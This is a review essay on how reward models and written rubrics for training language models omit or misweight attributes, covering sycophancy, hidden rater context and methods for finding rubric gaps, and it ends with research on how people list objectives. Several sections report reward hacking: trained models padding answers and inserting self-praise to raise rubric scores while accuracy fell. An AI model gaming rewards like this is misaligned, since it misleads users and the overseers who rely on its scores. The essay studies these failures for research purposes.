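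*From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward model whose developers had named the attribute. The model has a separate weight for each criterion, including sycophancy, which means flattering users or telling them what they want to hear. The weights were fitted to the choices of a language model instructed to follow a set of written principles. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Although the raters were not human, the example shows that naming an attribute doesn't guarantee that its weight will have the right sign.

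For lists, the reward models mostly reflect what people chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In the rewriting test, preference models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of the pairs. So if lists get too much credit, the cause is largely people's first impressions.

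### Findings that fit either explanation

Jargon is harder to classify. In the training data, human raters chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, a very slight preference. On the rewritten pairs, though, the reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges more than half the time. The models did equally badly on vague answers. Across the five attributes Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, an attribute's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The human figures come from only 100 pairs per attribute.

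The reward models overvalued jargon. This may be because jargon often appears in expert answers and the models could not measure expertise directly. Jargon would then have taken on the weight of the missing attribute, as clarity did in the worked example. Alternatively, raters might have had a small preference for jargon that training exaggerated, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

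Expressions of doubt raise the same problem. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it came with a warning. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released, Movva and colleagues also found that answers which expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 points less likely to win. Perhaps raters dislike doubt too much, or perhaps they dislike it only when the answer is obvious and the reward models cannot distinguish justified from unjustified doubt.

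A result from Community Alignment shows how such a mistake could arise. Answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability had usually been irrelevant to the question. A reward model that doesn't include relevance as an attribute could therefore learn the wrong weight for sustainability and penalize it everywhere, even when a user asks about it.

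The most worrying example comes from LMArena, a public website where users vote on answers. Refusing a request made an answer 31 points less likely to win, often against an answer with harmful content. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. Ignoring harm should not by itself push a model below chance, so this model may have given harm a weight with the wrong sign, or it may have ignored harm and penalized refusals. Reversing up to 1,000 of the votes raised the figure to 46.2% without making the model worse at other tasks, and this repair would work under either explanation.

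*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found that no reward model ranked high on every dimension tested. It suggests that the training data may have neglected some dimensions, or that training may have failed to balance them.

Correcting a single weight can also reveal a gap elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and, in some runs, subtracted points for length. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The reward evidently didn't protect accuracy well enough, but the experiment does not show whether the reward model left accuracy out or gave it too little weight.

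Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a real improvement from a shift to another fault, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. This is because training leads to new answers in which the attributes may be correlated differently, as when the covariance between clarity and accuracy changed sign. They recommend also testing the answers a system produces after training on the corrected reward, and tracking several attributes at once. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

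### When raters want different things

A reward model's input usually includes the question and the answer but nothing about the rater. Anything about the rater that affects their choice is then missing from the reward, even if it was obvious to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context".

In their example, an assistant helps high school students apply to college, and its developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose one point of value when the assistant mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grants is worth 1.2 points on average,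 but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward about 1.4 lower than leaving them out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. Borda count is a voting rule that takes little account of how strongly a minority feels. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, however many there are. In this example, the reward omits income, and the visible result is a wrong weight on information about grants.

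To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something outside the text affected the raters' choices. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The combined data covered both attributes but left out which one each rater had been asked to judge.

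The gap mattered when the researchers tested reward models on prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that gave each answer a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, did so for 13%. It was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which answers to harmless questions people found more helpful.

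Raters can also differ in ways that affect which answers they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon and prefer such answers. Other users rarely ask these questions. A reward model trained without information about who is asking may learn to favor jargon whenever a question is specialized, even though the preference comes from the experts. Assigning questions to raters at random, instead of having them ask their own, would remove this confusion, although experts and other users would still disagree.

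Adding more raters does not help if they share the same bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that a model trained on comparisons can learn the part of a bias that all raters share as if it were part of the true reward. The model cannot represent the part that differs between raters unless it knows who they are. Even small biases can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses how a rater's temporary state might affect judgments, and gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose one of two answers. This raises the fitted difference in reward by only about 0.12, but if the same shift occurs across a class of questions, training will consistently favour that kind of answer.

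Some datasets record which rater made each choice. Movva and colleagues used this information in one such dataset, Community Alignment, and found that raters differed most on formatting. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each rater a personal weight on this attribute, based on up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their other choices. The researchers chose not to personalize political attributes, because a system that learns those for each user could tell people only what they already believe.

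## What do written rubrics leave out, and can the gaps be found automatically?

Writing a rubric is the AI training task most like the one Bond and colleagues gave their students. The writer reads a question for a chatbot, such as "My baby has a fever", and lists what a good answer should do. A reward model fitted to comparisons can pick up attributes that nobody named, but a rubric contains only the criteria its writer thought of, and *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric."

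Developers use rubrics where no program can check the answer the way tests check code. Medical advice, for example, can be correct but incomplete, or complete but so long that a worried parent misses the line about calling an ambulance.

### From criteria to a reward

To turn a rubric into a reward, a language model acting as judge reads an answer and decides whether each criterion holds. In the version that Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use, the reward is

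reward = Σ wₖgₖ ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights.

Suppose a rubric gives three points for telling the patient to see a doctor, two for the correct dose and minus five for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor, omits the dose and avoids the combination gets three of the five available points, or 0.6. If it also recommends the combination, it gets −2/5, or −0.4. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a variant that gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. The two answers then score 0.8 and 0.3. Under either formula, an invented statistic doesn't lower the score, because no criterion covers it.

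The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Qualities the rubric leaves out can change in any direction that raises the score.

*RubricBench* (2026) counts the criteria a language model misses when it writes a rubric by comparing its list with a human-written one for the same question. This count measures something different from the students' omission rate, because the students recognized the missing objectives as their own, while these missing criteria are someone else's. A language model also decided which criteria matched, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 200 was 0.79.

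Who writes the rubric affects judgments. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average over 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be difficult.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A model can get a higher score than it deserves in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of the second, in which a rubric lacks an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two problems.

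They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly unreliable, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models of early 2026 then checked the judges' decisions with the same rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's errors also hurt the model trained with it on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. That model's score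 rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The judges mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer had not made, or accepted material that was only on the same topic as the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but the mix of the three kinds was similar.

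Better judging therefore removes much of the first problem. For the second, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the original model. The three leading models graded each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither verdict was a tie, removing the rubric changed their preference from the trained model to the original.

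The graders without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In another comparison, graded by one of the three models, all four main training runs lowered overall quality, though using the strong judge reduced the decline by roughly half on medical questions and by more on science questions.

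The "rubric-free" graders still had some written criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, told them to pay special attention to factual errors, and said that a long answer with several mistakes should score below a short, accurate one. The correctness score also depended on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A longer answer would therefore lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims were false. So the fall in correctness doesn't by itself mean that a larger share of the model's claims were false, though it is still serious, since a patient who reads four false claims is worse off than one who reads two.

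Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the judge has to check. Criteria about whether something is present, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about whether the answer is correct, or free of some fault, made up 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the others, down from 51.6%.

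Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). These findings are correlational. The researchers did not train a second model on rubrics with more criteria about faults, and they trained only one model per configuration.

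They also repeated the grading on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of about one. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that the answers to these questions grew less, by a factor of only 1.7. They suggest that the effects are smaller because HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, but that can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the graders who gave the ratings did not see them.

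### Why faults are harder to list

Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this and sticks to the relevant chemistry gets full marks, but so does one that adds that the milky substance is slightly soluble in acid, which is true but irrelevant.

A chemist can list what the answer should contain because the list is short, but the irrelevant or false statements someone could add are practically endless. Some faults also appear only during training. Rezaei and colleagues cite work in which models learned to add self-praise that few people would think to forbid beforehand, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge's ratings then tended to match the praise.

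If faults are harder to list, rubrics should contain fewer criteria about them, and they do. The 90.2% and 8.6% above come from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. In HealthBench, presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight and criteria about correctness or faults have 22.5%, so the physicians who wrote them also favored presence criteria, but less strongly. These figures depend on what each criterion checks, not on the sign of its weight. For example, "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" concerns a fault but can have a positive weight, as all criteria in the training rubrics did.

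A small share of the weight is only weak evidence of a gap, however, because one broad criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", can cover many errors. Correctness criteria had 3.6% of the weight in the RubricHub sample. With about 26 criteria per rubric, that is nearly one per rubric if their weights are typical. Many of these rubrics may therefore include correctness but give it too little weight, which is misweighting. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how many of the 500 rubrics omit correctness entirely. The trained model met the correctness criteria slightly more often than the original model did (39.1% against 36.2%), which suggests that many of them are too narrow to catch the errors the other graders noticed.

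Experts who know the usual mistakes can list many of them. In a chemistry rubric that Rezaei and colleagues print, six of the 20 criteria have negative weights, making up 41% of the total weight. Five of the six describe specific mistakes, such as proposing a molecule that cannot exist. But nothing in the rubric discourages an answer that is correct but three times too long.

### Does the weighted sum do the damage?

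*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal but proposes a different cause. In a weighted sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points on easier items. If telling someone to go to hospital and reminding them to drink water have equal weights, a model gains as much from the reminder, which is much easier to get right.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, divides a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that match stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Meeting two of three equally weighted criteria earns nothing, instead of two thirds of the points. A language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a sentence naming something that cancels the group's points, such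 as advice that delays urgent care.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with several versions of the reward. "Coverage" in the table is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. "Appropriateness" is the score on broader criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training did not use these broader criteria.

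| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
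| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Revising the weights recovered none of it, even though the revision tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the score, and penalized needless tests. So how a reward combines its criteria matters a good deal, even when the list stays the same.

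This does not show that the list was complete. Every trained model in the table remains far below the original on appropriateness. The version with one overall score is also hard to interpret. Its judge reads the whole checklist and gives a mark from 1 to 10, so some of its advantage may come from the judge considering things the checklist doesn't mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* itself notes that no criterion forbids burying the key decision under unrequested material. The result seems to require both the weighted sum, which rewards extra material, and the lack of this criterion, which leaves extra material without a penalty.

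The failure clauses are the only part of ProRubric that adds something the criteria lack. Their effect is clearest in an experiment without training, in which the researchers edited the original model's answers and recalculated the reward. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the weighted sum by +0.3 points, the all-or-nothing groups by −1.4 and ProRubric by −5.8. In training, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers removed only sentences with obvious failure wording, so the clauses' full effect may be larger. The clauses don't stop padding, however. ProRubric's answers still ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model.

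### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues try to fill the gaps as they appear. At each training step, the current model writes eight answers to a question, and a control model, either the original or the immediately preceding version, writes eight more. Another language model reads the answers in pairs, one from each source, together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns the meaningful ones into criteria and gives them weights. It may use only differences in the answers, not its own ideas about what would be good. After merging duplicates, the procedure adds about eight criteria to the question's rubric and calculates the reward.

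The researchers justify this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum, and the rubric has the correct weights for the criteria it lists but leaves others out. Each training step then moves the model in a slightly wrong direction, and

size of the error ≤ (how sensitive the model is to the update) × Σ|wₖ| over the missing criteria

If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 1, finding the one with weight 3 reduces this limit by three quarters. The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. If all the answers to a question do equally well on a missing criterion, leaving it out changes nothing, just as the assistant could ignore colleagues when they were equally pleasant in all three job offers.

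They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with general questions and human-written rubrics. The table shows percentage win rates on two standard tests in which a language model compares answers.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
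| Human-written plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written plus criteria from pairs (original model as control) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human-written plus criteria from pairs (previous version as control) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Training on the human rubrics alone raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-adjusted rate. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubric training makes answers longer without making them better. Adding the criteria from pairs raised the ordinary win rate by up to 8.6 points but the adjusted rate by at most 3.5, so much of the ordinary gain probably also comes from length. The remaining improvement is modest, though it also appears on Arena-Hard. On a set of difficult science questions with definite answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% with human rubrics alone to 38.1% with the added criteria.

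Comparing two answers worked better than examining one, perhaps because it is easier to notice how two answers differ than to notice what one lacks. But like training a reward model on comparisons, this method misses flaws that both answers share. If both models pad their answers equally, the comparison will not reveal the padding.

Many of the new criteria concern faults. One requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", and the method also added a criterion for the chemistry question that the answer be concise. Others require reproducible steps, practical feasibility or a proper treatment of uncertainty. Eight additions to a rubric of 10 to 18 criteria may not mean a high omission rate, even though the human authors had instructions to make their rubrics exhaustive, because nobody asked them whether they agreed with the additions. Someone planning a small laboratory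 synthesis, for example, may have no interest in "practical considerations for scale-up", another criterion added to the chemistry rubric.

### Probing a rubric before training

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for gaps before anyone trains on the rubric. Their method starts with five drafts by the same language model and sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. It keeps the draft whose criteria the stronger model passes more often than the weaker one by the widest margin. It then goes through these steps:

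| Step | What happens | Agreement with expert rubrics | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen draft | | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Fill from other drafts | Adds criteria from the four rejected drafts that the chosen one lacks | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check the question | Splits the user's request into separate requirements and adds any that the rubric misses | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Probe with a bad answer | Adds criteria for faults that slipped through | 0.388 | 28.3 |
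| Probe with a full-marks answer | Adds criteria for what is still missing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Prune | Removes criteria that seem misleading or too easy | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight other models twice, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's rubric. They measured agreement as the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over four sets of questions. A second round of adding and pruning brought this average to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method.

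In the bad-answer probe, a language model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A separate reviewer sees the question and answer, but not the rubric, and lists the answer's faults. Another step turns any faults the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. For a question about getting the anaesthetic lidocaine in a Nigerian village, this produced a criterion about warning signs, such as heavy bleeding, that call for urgent care. In the full-marks probe, the model tries to write a good answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and the reviewer looks for anything a careful expert would still add. For the same question, this produced a criterion about not delaying emergency care to look for lidocaine locally.

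The bad-answer probe produced the largest gain of any step, about half of it from finance and law questions. Filling from other drafts and checking the question produced no gain on average. But the researchers added the steps cumulatively in a fixed order and did not test removing them one at a time, so a step that showed no gain may still have helped a later one.

Added criteria can also make a rubric worse. For a question about a friend who can't breathe after eating peanuts, the additions reduced agreement with the physicians' ranking from 0.613 to 0.420. One added criterion penalized an answer for stating with certainty that the friend had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Pruning removed that criterion, and agreement rose to 0.925.

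Pruning removed seven criteria from that rubric, and all seven began with "Does not". One required that the answer not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home. The method had flagged most of them as too easy to satisfy, and Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future models are unlikely to make such mistakes and that listing every possible one is impractical. This is sensible for ranking today's models but riskier in training, because optimization can produce faults that none of the sample answers had. The reviewers are also instructed to ignore style and padding, so the probes are unlikely to reveal a missing criterion for conciseness, the quality that fell furthest in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

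Still, rubrics from this method worked fairly well as rewards. Tkachenko and colleagues used them to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, then tested the model on 500 others using physicians' rubrics. It scored 0.739, compared with 0.708 when trained with the best rival method's rubrics. It also scored higher with two other judges.

### Pooling lists and challenging the writer

Two of these techniques resemble ways of getting longer lists from people. One is to combine several people's lists, and the other is to tell someone that their list is incomplete and have them try again.

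Tkachenko and colleagues tested pooling by keeping every criterion from all five drafts. Agreement with experts rose from 0.364 to 0.402, but the average rubric grew to 103 criteria. They attribute the gain to broader coverage, but averaging may be a simpler explanation. Because they did not remove duplicates, the pooled score is a weighted average of the five drafts' scores, and averaging several noisy scores usually improves them even if no draft contains anything new. A selective version, which added only criteria that the chosen draft lacked, brought no gain.

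Language models may miss some criteria because they generate them and then discard them during selection. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, a model infers criteria for legal tasks from the instructions and documents, and its pool of candidates covers more of the human-written rubric than its final selection does. By contrast, the students studied by Bond and colleagues had not written their missing objectives down at all.

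Five drafts from one model are also less varied than lists from five people. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has a language model play five experts who each propose objectives, merges their proposals, and rates every criterion by how well it serves each objective. However, all five personas draw on the same model's knowledge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites evidence that a model's rubrics are consistent with one another but differ considerably from those of other models, so pooling rubrics from different models would probably add more than using several personas.

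The two probes are closer to a challenge, but they add a concrete example. A bad answer that meets every criterion gives the reviewer something specific to examine, whereas a person told only that a list is incomplete has to guess what is missing. However, in this method the same language model writes the rubric, the bad answer and the review. If the model lacks the information that a certain drug is dangerous in pregnancy, none of these steps is likely to reveal the danger.

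### What agreement with experts cannot show

Most of these studies treat an expert's rubric as the standard. *RubricRAG* (2026) does so explicitly with two measures. "Missed" is the share of the expert's criteria that a generated rubric fails to cover, and "hallucinations" is the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the expert's rubric. An important criterion that the expert forgot therefore counts as a hallucination if a language model generates it. Ranking agreement is a little more forgiving, but a generated rubric still scores lower if the extra criterion changes the order of the answers.

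The experts' rubrics have flaws. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly under the rubrics its physicians wrote, and they excluded one set of expert chemistry rubrics because the criteria were vague or inconsistent. Experts also use knowledge they don't write down. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher who had not worked with the community members applied rubrics based on their views. The researcher's agreement with another annotator was 0.92 for images of pallanguzhi, a South Indian board game, but only 0.64 for images of guide canes. Community members had judged the images partly by visual details that the written criteria did not mention.

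Grading without a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, can reveal gaps that experts share. If graders consistently dislike answers that the rubric favours, the rubric probably omits something or weights it badly. But the graders need to be reliable, and they may not be. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared science answers without a rubric, and one grader preferred the original model's answers in 1% of the decided cases while the other preferred them in 90%.

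Another approach is to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same question and see how far they overlap. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of finance and law questions, instead measures whether a second expert accepts what the first one wrote, much as the Seagate executives accepted the combined list in a meeting. Its experts had instructions to cover every aspect of a perfect response, and they agreed on the validity of the criteria 93.9% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the second expert would have written the same criteria, or what both would have left out.

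The overlap between two experts' lists would allow a rough estimate of how many criteria both missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one expert lists 15 criteria, another lists 12, and nine appear on both lists. The second expert found nine of the first one's 15, or 60%. If that expert finds 60% of all relevant criteria, the 12 on the second list imply a total of 20. The two lists together contain 18, so both experts missed about two. This estimate is probably too low, because experts tend to think of the same obvious criteria and overlook the same obscure ones.

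## Which ways of asking bring out more objectives?

Comparing two experts' rubrics gives a rough estimate of how many criteria both missed, but doesn't identify them. To find them, someone has to ask the experts again, and the way they ask affects how many the experts name. In 2010, two years after measuring how many objectives people leave out, Bond and colleagues published three experiments on what helps people think of more.

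### Why people miss their own objectives

The researchers first asked 94 students to imagine buying a poster for their room, write down what mattered to them and tick the relevant items on a list of 36. The students then explained why they had left some of the ticked items off their own lists. Of the 78 usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, which means never considering some kinds of objective. One student "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% described thinking too shallowly, which means stopping too early on every kind of objective, for example through "lack of thought".

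People often don't know why they failed to think of something, so Bond and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the 2008 studies. They sorted each master list into four categories, which for internships included professional skills and psychological benefits. Then they ranked the categories for each student by how many objectives the student had written down. In one study of 62 students, the best-covered category contained an average of 2.60 written objectives, and the worst-covered contained 0.58. If students had thought of the same share of their ticked objectives in every category, those averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36. Bond and colleagues took this as strong evidence of narrow thinking.

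This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because ranking the categories by what each student wrote creates a gap between top and bottom even if the student thinks of objectives at random. Suppose a student ticks 14 objectives, which fall into the four categories as four, four, three and three, and had already written down six of them at random. On average, the category with the most will contain 2.48 of the six, and the one with the fewest 0.57. The study's actual figures are close to these, so the students' lists were about as uneven as chance would make them.

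Older research gives better reasons to worry about narrowness. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people moved only a small part of those branches' probability to the branch for other problems, although they should have moved all of it. An incomplete list can therefore look nearly complete to its reader.

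Partial lists can also make the missing items harder to remember, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. For instance, someone who reads the names of 25 US states may then recall fewer of the other 25 than someone who reads none. Category names, by contrast, tend to help people recall the items in each category, and so does trying again. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups learned 36 words. One group reread the list after every attempt to recall it, while the other tried three times before each rereading. Both groups took about the same time to learn the words, because on later attempts people remembered some words they had seemed to forget.

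### Categories and examples

In the first of their three experiments, Bond and colleagues asked 20 doctoral students in business what mattered to them in choosing a dissertation topic. The students listed 7.25 objectives on average. They then saw category headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating", and added another 4.5.

The students then ticked an average of 21.9 objectives on a master list of 34. Their first lists had covered 9.6 of these, and their additions covered 2.9 more, a useful gain that still left about nine missing. About a week later, the students who had added anything rated the importance of their additions at 7.3 out of 9, against 7.7 for their original objectives. Every student got both the categories and a second attempt, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

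In the second experiment, Bond and colleagues gave 158 MBA students only one attempt to list their objectives for choosing a business school. The students wrote on a blank page, under category headings, or below four printed examples such as "school reputation".

| | Blank page | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives listed | 9.2 | 12.7 | 10.45 |
| Objectives missed, out of those later ticked | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |

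The 10.45 is adjusted for the examples that students would probably have thought of anyway. Students who were given the categories wrote longer lists but missed no fewer objectives. They seem to have split the same concerns into more specific items, so a list's length is a poor measure of how much it covers.

The experiment is decent evidence that examples don't help, but weaker evidence that they hurt. The examples appear to have done harm, as part-list cueing would predict, but Bond and colleagues do not explain how they counted the four printed objectives when students ticked them later. Students with a blank page had thought of 2.24 of those four on average. If the researchers counted the printed objectives as missed because the students who saw them hadn't come up with them, that would account for most of the difference of 2.9.

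### A warning and a target

In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.39 on average, and then received one of six requests to extend the list. One group only reviewed the list. The other five groups first read a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives and can find more with some thought.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
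|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning and categories | 3.56 | 81% |
| Warning and "at least three more" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning and "at least six more" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning and "at least nine more" | 4.87 | 87% |

People who only check their list apparently tend to find it satisfactory. The warning made the largest difference, and adding categories to it brought no statistically reliable gain. Students who had already chosen an internship listed about as many objectives as those who were still looking.

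However, students may have added some of these objectives just to satisfy the request. The study was an assignment for a course on decision making, and its instructions told students that research had shown their lists to be incomplete. The number of additions also rose by about 0.3 for each extra objective requested, as one would expect if some students were padding their lists. But students asked for nine fell well short of that number, so many of them did stop when they ran out of ideas.

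Students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28). The warning may have influenced these ratings, because it told students that forgotten objectives are just as important as remembered ones. The doctoral students got no such message and still rated their additions almost as highly, but only 16 of them had added any.

A bigger problem is that Bond and colleagues report only how many objectives the students added, not how many matched new items on the master list. The doctoral students' 4.5 additions covered only 2.9 new items, and in the business school experiment, longer lists did not reduce the number missed. If the doctoral students' ratio held here, the 4.87 additions would cover about three new items. The warning and the targets certainly produce longer lists, and probably more complete ones, but nobody has measured how much more complete.

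### Asking real stakeholders

Haag and colleagues tested similar aids on 71 people with a stake in five decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. These participants named an average of 3.3 objectives each when simply asked to brainstorm, about half as many as the business students, and consistently missed some that they later considered important.

The researchers tried category headings, an exercise in taking somebody else's perspective, and a master list. Only the master list substantially increased the range and number of objectives, bringing the average to 12 per person. Ticking objectives on a list is easier than remembering them, and people may tick some that matter little to them. But the category headings also failed to help much with the MBA students, which suggests that a heading alone does little for people who can't think of anything to put under it.

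Together, the participants produced 30 to 38 distinct objectives for each decision, and Haag and colleagues found that five to nine people were enough to generate them all. This encouragingly small number may depend largely on the master list. If the full set contains 34 objectives and each person ticks 12 at random, five people will cover 89% of the set and nine will cover 98%. If nine people each write down 3.3 at random without a list, they will cover only about 60%. Five to nine people can also be too few if they all have the same job. Five engineers may agree quickly on what matters in a sewage plant and still overlook what the neighbours care about.

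Bond and colleagues recommend that members of a group write their lists separately, and try to double their length, before anyone discusses them. Otherwise people tend to pursue the ideas they hear instead of their own. The group then combines the lists, removes duplicates and adds whatever the discussion brings up. Keeney did something similar at Seagate Software, where he interviewed people individually before making a combined list. For a public decision, the agency should also show each stakeholder where the combined list covers their objectives. This advice is sensible, but none of the experiments compared it with starting from a group discussion.

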